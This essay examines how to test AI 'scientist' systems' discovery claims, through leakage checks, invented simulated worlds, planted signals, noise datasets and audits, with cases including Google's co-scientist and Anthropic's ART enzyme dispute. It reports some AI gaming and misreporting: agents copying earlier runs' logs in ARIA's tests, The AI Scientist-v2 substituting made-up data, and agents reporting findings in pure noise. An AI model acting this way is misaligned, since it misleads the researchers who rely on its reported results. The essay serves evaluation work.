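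CASP also offers a way to narrow the gap. Some of its targets are proteins whose structures nobody has determined when the organisers send out the sequences, but which a laboratory expects to have within weeks. The question is therefore still open when the system answers it, and the laboratory cannot leak or unconsciously hint at a result it does not yet have. Developers of an AI scientist can likewise ask laboratories for experiments that are already under way, and seal the system's predictions before the measurements come in.

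## Checking that the answer had not leaked

Most tests have to use answers that already exist, and those can leak. An answer has leaked if it, or a decisive part of it, reached the system by any route before or during the test.

Even a small chance of a leak weakens a test a great deal. Suppose a capable system would find the withheld answer 90% of the time, and an incapable one would hit on it by luck 1% of the time. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 90 in favour of the capable system. Now let *ℓ* be the probability that the answer leaked, and assume that either kind of system will repeat an answer it has been given. The ratio becomes

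(*ℓ* + 0.9(1 − *ℓ*)) ÷ (*ℓ* + 0.01(1 − *ℓ*))

A 5% chance of a leak lowers the ratio from 90 to about 15, and a 20% chance lowers it to about 4. At a 5% chance, choosing an answer that is ten times harder to guess raises the ratio only from about 15 to 18, so effort is better spent on reducing the chance of a leak.

### The routes and their checks

| Route | Check | What the check cannot exclude |
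|---|---|---|
| Training data | Use a model whose training ended before the answer existed, or ask the model for the answer without giving it the data or a search tool | An earlier talk, thesis or draft in the training text; knowledge that the model has but does not produce when asked |
| Live search | Cut the system off from the internet, or log every query, page and search snippet | Pages with a wrong date; facts the model learned in training |
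| The prompt | Publish every word, and see whether specialists who don't know the answer can guess it from the prompt | A hint in the choice of question |
| Supplied papers | Repeat the run with each paper left out in turn | The same paper in the training data |
| User conversations | Compare the dates and privacy settings of the conversations with the date when the training data closed, and inspect the record of who opened them | An idea that reached the developers by word of mouth; gaps in records that only the company holds |
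| Shared files | Start on a clean machine with a published list of files, and switch off any memory between sessions | A hint inside legitimate data, such as a column name or the order of the rows |

Training data are the hardest of these to check. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, notes that companies keep much of this text private and that the public has no tool for searching it. Even if the text were searchable, a search might miss an answer that appeared in another language or in different words. Models also do not store a source with each fact. As the Czech site Centrum.cz explains, it is therefore very hard to tell afterwards whether a particular article steered a model towards a hypothesis.

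Dates are more useful than searches, and the Kosmos team relied on them in its study of neurons. But researchers often present a result at conferences long before they post it. Mossel adds that companies keep updating most of the major models, so the version used may not be the one whose training date the company announced.

A team can easily test for a leak by asking the model the same question without the dataset, though the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose the team asks fifty times. If the model names the right mechanism as often as it did with the data, then analyzing the data contributed little, and the model either remembered the answer or found it easy to guess. If it never names the mechanism, that is some evidence that it didn't remember the answer. But a model may recall a fact only when given the right cue, and the dataset may be that cue.

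A team can also pick questions whose answers have had no time to spread. For Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, the company's model Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Two of the targets came from the latest competitions held by the company Adaptyv Bio, so that Claude could not draw on earlier successes from its training data or the web. But Claude had access to the entries for four of the six contests, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, and Anthropic told it not to start from existing binders. That instruction is a much weaker safeguard than blocking access to the entries. Anthropic also required Claude to check that its designs were original, and anyone with the sequences could repeat that check. It would catch a copied binder, but it could miss a design that copied only where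 an earlier entry attached to the target.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared truths. Map publishers used to add streets that did not exist, which a rival would include only by copying the map. An investigator can likewise look for errors, odd notation or arbitrary cut-offs that appear in both an unpublished draft and an AI system's report. Researchers can also put a canary, a long random string, in their drafts beforehand. If a later model can complete the string, the draft was almost certainly in its training data. Failure to complete it is only weak evidence that the draft was absent, because models do not memorize every string in their training data.

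Mossel would go much further and have developers publish the training code, the whole training dataset in searchable form, the model itself and the full log of prompts and responses before anyone accepts a discovery as the work of their AI system. The log may need to cover more than one chat, because many models carry summaries from one conversation into another. He also worries about large teams. In one collaboration between Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao, many researchers worked on 67 problems at the same time, and an insight from one person's session could have ended up in another's.

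The leading AI companies do not publish the training data or the weights of their best models, so this standard would disqualify most of the discoveries they announce. It is also stricter than any standard scientists apply to people, since nobody demands a searchable record of everything a biologist has read. But Mossel objects only to using a discovery as proof that a machine can reason, and for that purpose it matters a great deal what the machine had already read. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to publish the complete log of prompts, supplied papers and searches, and to let an outside examiner search the training data for the disputed answer.

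### Known, combined or new

A thorough search for leaks nearly always finds something, because every discovery builds on earlier work. The examiner then has to work out how much of the claim was already available. The way to do this is to split the claim into parts and look for each part in documents from before the run:

- If a single document states the whole claim, the system has found a known result.
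- If several documents state the parts but none draws the conclusion, the system has combined published pieces.
- If a decisive part appears in no document, and the system got it from data or by its own reasoning, the finding is new.

Combining published findings can be valuable. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed some papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reporting that blood is unusually viscous in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No paper had connected the two findings. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later supported the suggestion.

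A search for exact matches will not catch results that are only trivially new. Mossel cites GNoME, an AI system whose developers announced 2.2 million new crystal structures in 2023. Specialists later objected that many were unstable or slight variations of known compounds. He also cites AlphaTensor, DeepMind's program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices, because other researchers showed that standard search methods could find some of its algorithms. This second example is less convincing, because an algorithm that nobody had written down is still new, even if it was easier to find than people had thought.

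These categories concern what was public. A finding can be new to the literature even though another laboratory has held it unpublished for years. In that case the later team was not the first to find it, whether or not anything leaked.

### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

The best-known match between an AI system and an unpublished result is one of the combinations. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which several AI agents search the literature, propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them in a tournament. One test of the system used a question about bacteria whose answer a group at Imperial College London had found in the laboratory but not yet published.

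The question concerns phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Many phages consist of a capsid, a shell that holds the DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can enter. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, which make their own capsids but no tails, so they depend on phages to spread. A phage usually infects a narrow range of bacteria, yet biologists had found cf-PICIs in several species. The Imperial group, led by José Penadés and Tiago Costa, had worked out that this happens because the islands' capsids can attach to the tails of different phages, and each kind of tail gives access to different bacteria.

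The system's top-ranked hypothesis was the same as the laboratory's answer, that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to expand their host range. Penadés told the BBC that he was so surprised he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

But the system did not need access to Penadés's computer to obtain part of the answer. Gottweis and colleagues describe the instruction as a request to hypothesise how cf-PICIs exist across multiple bacterial species, with no mention of tails. But the researchers also supplied background on the islands, and New Scientist reported in March 2025 that this material included a 2023 paper by Penadés's group, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. The system was therefore given both the puzzle and the fact that the islands take tails from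 phages. It had to add that the tails could come from phages that infect other species.

That last step had not been obvious to the researchers. According to New Scientist, when they wrote the 2023 paper they thought an island could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and they later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have succeeded because it did not apply a restriction that the experts had assumed. Penadés told the magazine that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and credited the system with putting them together.

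The match is reasonable evidence that the system can draw the right conclusion from the right papers and rank it above the alternatives, but poor evidence that it can find a mechanism without being given most of it. Penadés and Costa are also co-authors of Google's paper, and the researchers who posed the question knew the answer, so their choice of question may have helped the system. The match is also a single success, which rules out only success rates below 5% by the method of the previous section.

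Two further experiments would show how much the supplied paper contributed. Google could ask the system the same question without giving it the 2023 paper, although its models may also have been trained on it. Or Google could give the same material to microbiologists who had not heard of the result and ask them to rank their own hypotheses. If most of them ranked borrowed tails first, the system did no better than most microbiologists would with the same material.

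### Anthropic's enzyme claim

In September 2026 a similar dispute arose over a finding that nobody had set up as a test. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Anthropic said Claude had reached it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

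In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report using instances of Claude to survey reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The instruction was more specific than the announcement suggests. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, it directed the agents towards undescribed partner genes right beside the enzyme's own gene, but did not mention repeated DNA.

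About 950 agent sessions ran for 21 hours and processed about 210 million tokens, the fragments of text a language model reads and writes. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the 20 most promising. During the search, a supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just in front of one unusual group of reverse transcriptase genes. That agent loaded the sequence as plain letters and called it "spectacular" because a repeating pattern was visible by eye. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*).

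Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. It has three parts: the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene of unknown function, and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats in units of about 200 DNA letters.

Anthropic's scientists confirmed one thing about how ART behaves by expressing its repeat arrays in the laboratory. The arrays produced a set of distinct short RNAs. In older published measurements of SA1, a phage that infects staphylococci, these short RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the RNA copied from the phage's DNA fifteen minutes after infection. An array that produces so much RNA probably does something for the phage.

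Nobody knows what that is. Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses the short RNAs, or that the system cuts or edits anything. ART also only partly resembles CRISPR. The DNA around it lacks the *cas* genes, which code for the proteins CRISPR depends on, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote of "a molecular machine that we suspect could represent a new gene editing mechanism", quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. One biologist objected in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, according to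 MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*.

The claim to novelty is modest when each part is considered separately. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described a reverse transcriptase in the jumbo phage MarsHill and a non-coding region next to it. Anthropic acknowledges that the enzyme was known, and claims only that Claude seems to be the first to recognise the array and the partner protein. Its scientists had told the agents to look for partner genes, so the array is the part they had not been told to look for. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Amodei also mentioned a Stanford team that had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

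### The Copenhagen group's unpublished work

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years and sharing its research with Claude, as reported in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group used data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says its AI located by itself. Over the past three years, he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of manuscripts about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used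 them to train later models.

Mestre calls the two results "essentially the same finding". According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and concedes that he cannot prove a leak. He thinks it more likely that the search relied far more on earlier knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Similarly, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. People also chose which of the agents' candidates to take into the laboratory.

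Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The first claim doesn't address Mestre's complaint, because his work was unpublished. The other two do, but only Anthropic can inspect the records that would confirm them. In 2025 the company began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats, so the setting on Mestre's account during those three years also matters.

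Anthropic's best evidence that the answer had not leaked is the session transcripts. Yoon and colleagues report that the agent found the family by reading the DNA directly, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The repeats are in the public sequence, so an agent could notice them without having seen the Danish dissertation. The transcripts are less informative about why the agents had earlier chosen this group of enzymes for a closer look. A random choice of 20 candidates out of 3,500 would include ART only 0.6% of the time. The choice was far from random, since the agents were looking for oddities, but a partly memorized draft could have influenced it without leaving a trace in the transcripts.

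The use of the same 2022 data proves little about whether the answer leaked. If only a few public datasets record what such a phage does during an infection, any two groups studying the question will use the same one.

Repeating the search would be more informative. Anthropic could use a model whose training ended before Mestre's first uploads, or outsiders could use another company's model that had never received his drafts. If ART regularly reached the top 20, a leak would not be needed to explain the result. If it never did, a leak would seem more likely, though a weaker model might just be worse at the task. Mestre could also give his dated drafts to a neutral examiner, who would compare them with the transcripts and look for shared errors or arbitrary choices, such as where each side drew the boundaries of the array. As Recul notes, nobody outside can yet compare the two bodies of evidence.

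### Private sessions with Codex

Mathematicians had already raised the same kind of doubt after OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations. They asked whether the system that produced the proof could have drawn on mathematicians' private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI denied that the system had done so.

This is harder to investigate than the enzyme dispute. Mestre's drafts describe a particular family of genes, which an examiner can look for by name. In mathematics the decisive contribution may be a one-line suggestion, such as trying a certain change of variables, that two people can easily think of separately. A search of the training data for matching text would probably miss it. The most useful evidence would be dates. If the training data was collected before the sessions, and the system had no access to stored conversations while it worked, the sessions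 could not have reached it directly. They could still have influenced the people who chose the problem or suggested an approach. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to show who had opened the sessions and publish the prompts.

Researchers who use these tools can publish a hash of each draft before uploading it, so that they can later prove what they had written by that date. This establishes who had the idea first, but not whether it leaked from their draft.

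### A leaked claim can still be true

None of these disputes is a reason to think the claims are false. Phage tails carry cf-PICIs between species whether or not Google's system had read the 2023 paper, and a valid proof remains valid if its main idea came from someone's private session. If Mestre's group and Claude found the ART pattern independently, Mestre's complaint even supports Anthropic's claim that the pattern exists, because their agreement counts as a second observation. If Claude learned of the pattern from Mestre's drafts, the agreement adds nothing, and the case for ART rests on the DNA sequences and the RNA measurements.

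A leak can also spread an error. If the withheld answer is wrong and the system has read it, the system will repeat the mistake and pass the test.

Leaked answers harm developers mainly by making them trust the system's other claims too much. Suppose a system gets 60 out of 100 test questions right, but the answers to 30 of them had leaked and it got all of those right. On the other 70 questions it was right 30 times, or 43%. Answers cannot leak when nobody has them yet, so 43% is the better guide to the system's open-ended work. Suppose the developers then apply a check that passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If they assumed that 60% of the system's claims were true, they would expect 7% of the claims that pass to be false. If they assumed 43%, they would expect 13%.

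## Testing the system on invented worlds and on data with nothing to find

An examiner can program a small simulated world with its own laws, give the system instruments for experimenting in it, and compare the laws the system reports with the ones in the program. This avoids most of the trouble with answers taken from nature, which can leak and which the examiner may have wrong. The model cannot have memorised the invented laws if the examiner wrote them after the model's training ended and kept them private. Scoring the result also requires no knowledge of real chemistry or genetics.

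### Albert's five worlds

The British research funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency) published a test of this kind in June 2026. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds that loosely resemble chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a network of causes and effects. Each has about five rules, which make things behave as they never would on Earth. The AI scientist being tested, Albert, gets three to six instruments per world, each of which acts on the world, measures it or does both. Albert can experiment for up to 24 hours and must then submit its best theory.

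Albert divides the work among five agents:

- The Explorer takes the first measurements.
- The Theorist reads the records and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, each with an experiment.
- The Director chooses which hypothesis to test, or decides that the theory is complete and submits it.
- The Technician carries out the experiment and has instructions not to change the plan.
- The Chronicler condenses old records when they grow too long for the model to read at once.

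The Explorer works only at the start, and the other agents then repeat their steps until the Director submits. Because each agent has one job, the examiners can often tell whether a failure came from poor hypotheses, a bad choice of experiment, careless execution or a summary that left out information.

ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only its best run. Graders built on GPT and Gemini models compared the theories with the true rules, and people checked many of the verdicts. The table gives the results for two of the newest models.

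| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | All but one rule | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics, physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

These scores show what a model can find at its best. The scoring also does not penalize false rules. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge that a model that finds three real rules and reports two false ones may score the same as a model that reports only three real rules, even though just 60% of the first model's claims are true.

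Even an invented answer can leak during the test. In ARIA's early runs, agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes looked through previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments. ARIA now isolates each run and keeps the details of the worlds secret to keep them out of future training data. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether Albert's instruments could have revealed every rule. A fair examiner has to accept either of two sets of rules if no permitted experiment can distinguish them.

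### Discovering a law without being told to look

Albert knew that there were rules to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left out that hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put 12 language models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and asked them to explore freely and report what they learned. They altered one physical law in 14 versions of the room, for example by making red balls attract each other, and kept physics normal in a fifteenth. The models had up to 100 turns to push and throw things and build apparatus such as pendulums.

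A language model with access to the hidden law judged each report. It counted a discovery only if the tested model had stated the law completely and supported its claims with its own experiments. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but never with adequate evidence. Astra had evidence for what it reported in 97.6% of its runs, but it usually stopped before it had the whole law. In one room, it showed that two red balls attracted each other but did not work out how the force changed with distance. When the researchers told Astra that the laws might be unusual and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%.

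The test can reward choosing an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations, as Astra did in its best work. In one room, a red and a blue ball exchanged colours when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. This could mean either that balls swap colours on contact or that each ball flips between red and blue. Astra collided two red balls. Both would have turned blue if balls flipped, but they stayed red, so Astra correctly concluded that balls swap colours.

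Examiners should score the law itself as well as how closely it fits the data, because the closest fit does not always come from the most accurate law. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max produced the best fit to measurements of how gold nuclei capture neutrons, but its law included a resonance that was not in the data. GPT-5.5 recovered a complete hidden law of optics while fitting the data worse than the reference solution. Another task added a hidden change to the Beer–Lambert law, a textbook formula for how much light a solution absorbs. All 14 models recovered the textbook form, but none found the complete altered law. If the test had used only the textbook law, all of them would have received full marks for a formula they could have remembered.

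*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) scores both prediction and explanation. Agents have a fixed number of rounds to experiment on particles that obey a hidden force law. They must then predict unseen trajectories and explain the law well enough to meet a human-written rubric.

### Are invented worlds too clean?

One objection to testing on invented worlds is that real laboratories are messier than any simulation. In 2003 the detectors of LIGO, the American observatory for gravitational waves, recorded a possible burst of these waves, which are tiny distortions of space. Weinstein (2017) recounts in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* that the signal was the noise of a propeller plane whose pilot had got lost and flown low over one of the sites. Private pilots may not fly there, so the team had no procedure for excluding planes, and nobody programming a simulated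 observatory would have thought to include a lost pilot.

A high score in an invented world is therefore weak evidence of how a system will cope with faulty instruments and unforeseen disturbances. A low score is more informative, because a system that cannot work out five rules with instruments that always behave as described will probably struggle to work out an unknown number of rules with instruments that sometimes don't.

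This reply is good but not conclusive, because invented worlds are also harder than real ones in one respect. A model's knowledge of biology helps it study a real cell but may mislead it in a world where genes behave differently. A system that fails in Albert's genetics world might still be useful to a geneticist. But its failure counts against the idea that it can discover unfamiliar laws by experiment, which is what developers claim when they say their system goes beyond what it has read.

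Rowstron and Chadha raise a different worry, that worlds written with a model's help may suit that model. Yang and colleagues provide a little evidence against this. They also had GPT-6 Astra design three harder rooms based on one of its earlier successes, and Astra failed to discover the complete laws in any of them.

### A false signal in real data

An examiner can hide an invented effect in real data, which combines a known answer with real noise. LIGO and its European partner Virgo did this in their observing run of 2009–2010. According to LIGO's account, the analysts agreed beforehand that a few colleagues would secretly add some number of fake signals, possibly zero, and put the details in an envelope. Everyone knew which four people were responsible, but as LIGO's spokeswoman, Gabriela González, says in *Certainty is a contact sport*, an excerpt from Nicola Twilley's reporting, "we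 didn't know what, when, or whether."

On 16 September 2010 the detectors picked up what looked like two very heavy objects spiralling into each other. The analysts suspected a fake but treated it as real. They alerted observatories, which found nothing unusual. They looked for faults that could have affected detectors thousands of kilometres apart, and calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. Hundreds of scientists spent six months on the signal. One recalls in Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* that they had never worked so hard, and wondered every day whether it was all a joke.

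An independent committee reviewed the work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. They had a paper ready when they opened the envelope on 14 March 2011 and learned that the signal was fake.

The analysts had found the fake signal at the right time, but they had placed it in the wrong part of the sky and attributed it to two black holes, when the answer in the envelope was a neutron star and a black hole. The people who made the fake had used old software with two errors, an outdated model of the wave and a wrong sign in the signal for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they recovered the correct properties. People who plant an effect can make mistakes in it, so they should test it before using it to test anyone else.

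The exercise showed that the collaborations could detect a signal of this kind and carry the analysis through to a finished paper. It also made them agree, before they had a real discovery, on how much evidence one would need. Weinstein thinks the possibility of a fake was itself valuable, because it gave even the most hopeful analyst a reason to doubt. But the exercise was only one success, and LIGO cautioned that the first real signal might look nothing like the fake.

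The same method would work for an AI scientist. An examiner could take real measurements of gene activity in patients and healthy people, pick a gene at random, and raise its values in the patients by a known amount. The examiner would do this in half of the files and seal a list of the changes. The gene has to be random because a system could otherwise guess one that is already famous for its link to the disease. The examiner also has to keep the list after the test, so that people can tell planted effects from real ones. When LIGO detected its first real signal in September 2015, the analysts first thought it might be another fake. They could rule this out because a separate data channel recorded every injection.

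### Data with nothing to find

Planting an effect in data tests whether a system can find it. An examiner also needs data with no effect, to measure how often the system reports one anyway. LIGO's analysts make such data by shifting one detector's record in time relative to the other's. A gravitational wave reaches both sites within a hundredth of a second, so a match between records shifted by much more than that must be a coincidence. Ten days of observation contain about ten million usable segments, which can be paired in roughly 10¹⁴ ways. This lets the analysts measure how often noise alone produces a match as strong as the one they are considering.

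The usual way to make a table of data with nothing to find is to shuffle each column separately. Every column keeps its values, but any relationship between columns disappears. An examiner can also shuffle only the outcome, such as which patients recovered, or generate random numbers. The examiner then gives the system the same instructions it would get with real data and counts how often it reports a finding.

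Developers seldom do this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, reports that few of them check whether a result could be an artefact of noise, and that many of their studies lack an explicit null hypothesis. But a few groups have measured how often AI agents find something in data that contain nothing:

| Test | Data | False or unsupported findings |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER, with a target of at most 10% | Three sets of tasks with shuffled columns | 8–10% |
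| POPPER's agents with a standard way of combining results | The same | 17–31% |
| Four leading agents, asked for a compelling finding | Simulated data with no effects | 54–98% |
| 12 models exploring the room with normal physics | Simulated room | 36% |

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) report the highest rates, in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and counted how often the reported p-value was 0.05 or lower. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect, so an analysis fixed in advance would pass 5% of the time on data with no effect. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%. By the formula for multiple analyses given earlier, someone who tried 15 independent analyses and reported the best would be expected to pass 54% of the time, and reaching 98%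 would take about 76 analyses.

Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also chosen which analyses to count after seeing the data. Gunsilius and colleagues bring the rate close to 5% with a correction that reruns the agent on parts of the dataset.

The request for a compelling finding surely contributed to these rates, so a developer should run the noise test with the prompt the system will get in practice. The examiner should score the written conclusion as well as the p-value. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to look for the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. One agent hardly changed its regressions but more often concluded that they supported the hypothesis. The other agent's behavior barely changed.

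In the room with normal physics, 13 of the 36 reports (36%) were rejected. Some claimed a new law, and others gave an unsupported explanation for something ordinary. For example, DeepSeek-Flash attributed a ball's longer roll on a grey floor tile to lower friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so it may have started faster.

### Controlling false findings with POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system designed to keep the rate of false findings below a chosen limit. POPPER tests hypotheses such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a protein that immune cells use as a signal). One agent, which sees a description of what each table contains but not the data, proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis. Another agent tests for that consequence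 and returns a p-value.

POPPER converts each p-value *p* into an e-value, *κp*^(*κ* − 1), where *κ* is a number between 0 and 1. If there is no effect, an e-value averages at most 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1 ÷ *α*, where *α* is the highest acceptable rate of false findings. With *α* at 10%, the product has to reach 10. If there is no effect, the probability that it ever does is at most 10%, so POPPER can stop testing as soon as the product reaches 10, which Fisher's method, the standard technique in the table, does not allow.

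In the ZAP70 example, *κ* is 0.5, so each e-value is 0.5 ÷ √*p*. The first test found nothing (*p* = 1), which gave an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and an e-value of 5.3, raising the product to 2.7. A third test produced no result, and POPPER seems to have counted it as another e-value of 0.5. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and an e-value of 23. This took the product to about 31, and POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

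This guarantee holds only if the p-values are valid and each test is relevant to the hypothesis, and both depend on the language model. When Huang and colleagues removed the step that screens out irrelevant tests, the rate of false findings rose to as much as 34%. With the smaller model Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 78% on one set of tasks. The mathematics was the same in every version, so only the test on shuffled data revealed the problem.

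POPPER also accepted 58–64% of the hypotheses that the researchers took to be true. Dividing this by its rate of false findings gives a likelihood ratio of 6 or 7, so a claim with a 5% chance of being true would have about a 25% chance after passing. That makes POPPER useful for deciding which hypotheses to pursue, but passing is far from enough to establish a surprising one.

### Why agents find something in noise

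Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, compared an agent's answers on real and shuffled data. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and ran it 100 times on the real version and 100 times on a shuffled one. It answered on a scale from 0 (a firm no) to 100 (a firm yes). They also made changes that should not affect the answer, such as renaming columns or stating that the answer was probably yes.

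On shuffled data the average answer was always well below 50, but the agent sometimes gave a strong yes. When it did, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. On the real data, a single run could produce a yes for any of the 11 questions. Over all the runs, only five questions had both an average above 50 and answers clearly different from those on shuffled data.

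Asking an agent how sure it is doesn't work well, though it would take fewer resources. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent read each analysis and estimate how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, these estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual frequency.

A noise test can also be too easy. Shuffling every column may produce impossible records, such as five-year-olds with mortgages, and a capable agent may notice that someone has scrambled the data. Shuffling only the outcome column avoids this. A system that never reports anything would pass every noise test, so the examiner should mix in datasets with planted effects.

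The examiner also has to confirm that the system analysed the file it was given. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), the added-noise study described at the beginning, reports that in five runs The AI Scientist-v2 often used a smaller or made-up dataset instead, apparently to save computing time. A false finding that comes from made-up data needs a different fix from one that comes from the supplied data.

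### How many noise datasets are enough?

Suppose a system analyses 30 independent datasets of pure noise and reports no findings. Its false-alarm rate, *r*, is the share of such datasets in which it would report at least one finding. The probability of no false alarms in 30 datasets is (1 − *r*)³⁰, which is 5% when *r* is 9.5%. At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out only false-alarm rates above about 10%.

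Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The approximation is poor for very small *n*. GPT-6 Astra made only three reports from the normal room and none was rejected, so the upper limit on its rejection rate is still 63%.

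| Noise datasets | Upper limit with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The extra datasets are worth using when real effects are rare. As with the false-pass rates at the beginning, most of a system's findings can be false at a rate of 10% but true at 1%.

One false alarm in 30 raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate from 9.5% to about 15%. A developer who then adjusts the prompt and tries again needs new noise datasets, because the adjustment may only have fixed the system's behaviour on the old ones. Thirty shuffles of one spreadsheet measure the false-alarm rate only for that spreadsheet, so they do not count as 30 independent datasets. The rate may be quite different for brain scans or a century of temperature records.

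## Auditing the analysis behind a claim

Tests that use withheld answers, invented worlds or noise datasets measure how reliable a system is. Somebody still has to go through the analysis behind a particular claim to find out whether the claim follows from its data. Developers who don't know the field can organise most of this work, because much of it involves comparing records, such as the report and the code that supposedly produced it.

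### The steps of an audit

1. Split the report into claims. Label each one as a result of data analysis, a statement about the literature or an interpretation.
2. Write down how many runs, analyses and drafts came before the report, including those that nobody kept.
3. Trace each claim to its code or source. Check that the code does what the report describes, and that the cited paper contains the statement.
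4. Run the code again on a clean machine. Then ask someone who has not seen the code to write a new analysis from the report's description.
5. Build a null model for each important claim. This is a simulation of what the same analysis would yield if there were no real effect.
6. Draw a random sample of the claims and give it to outside experts, who judge each claim without seeing the system's reasoning. Mix in claims from papers by people, and some that the auditor knows to be false.

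The quickest steps come first because they often make the later ones unnecessary. If the report describes an experiment that the code never ran, the auditor doesn't need to build a null model for it. The sample in the last step has to be random, because choosing claims by how doubtful or polished they look would bias the estimate of the system's reliability.

### 102 statements from Kosmos

Mitchener and colleagues used a version of the last step to measure the accuracy of Kosmos, the AI scientist that had reproduced results from three earlier studies. They took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports they considered representative. Experts tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or a literature search, then marked it as supported or refuted. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited, so its reasoning could not influence them.

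The researchers give the results as percentages, but only one set of whole numbers adds up to 102 and produces all of them:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

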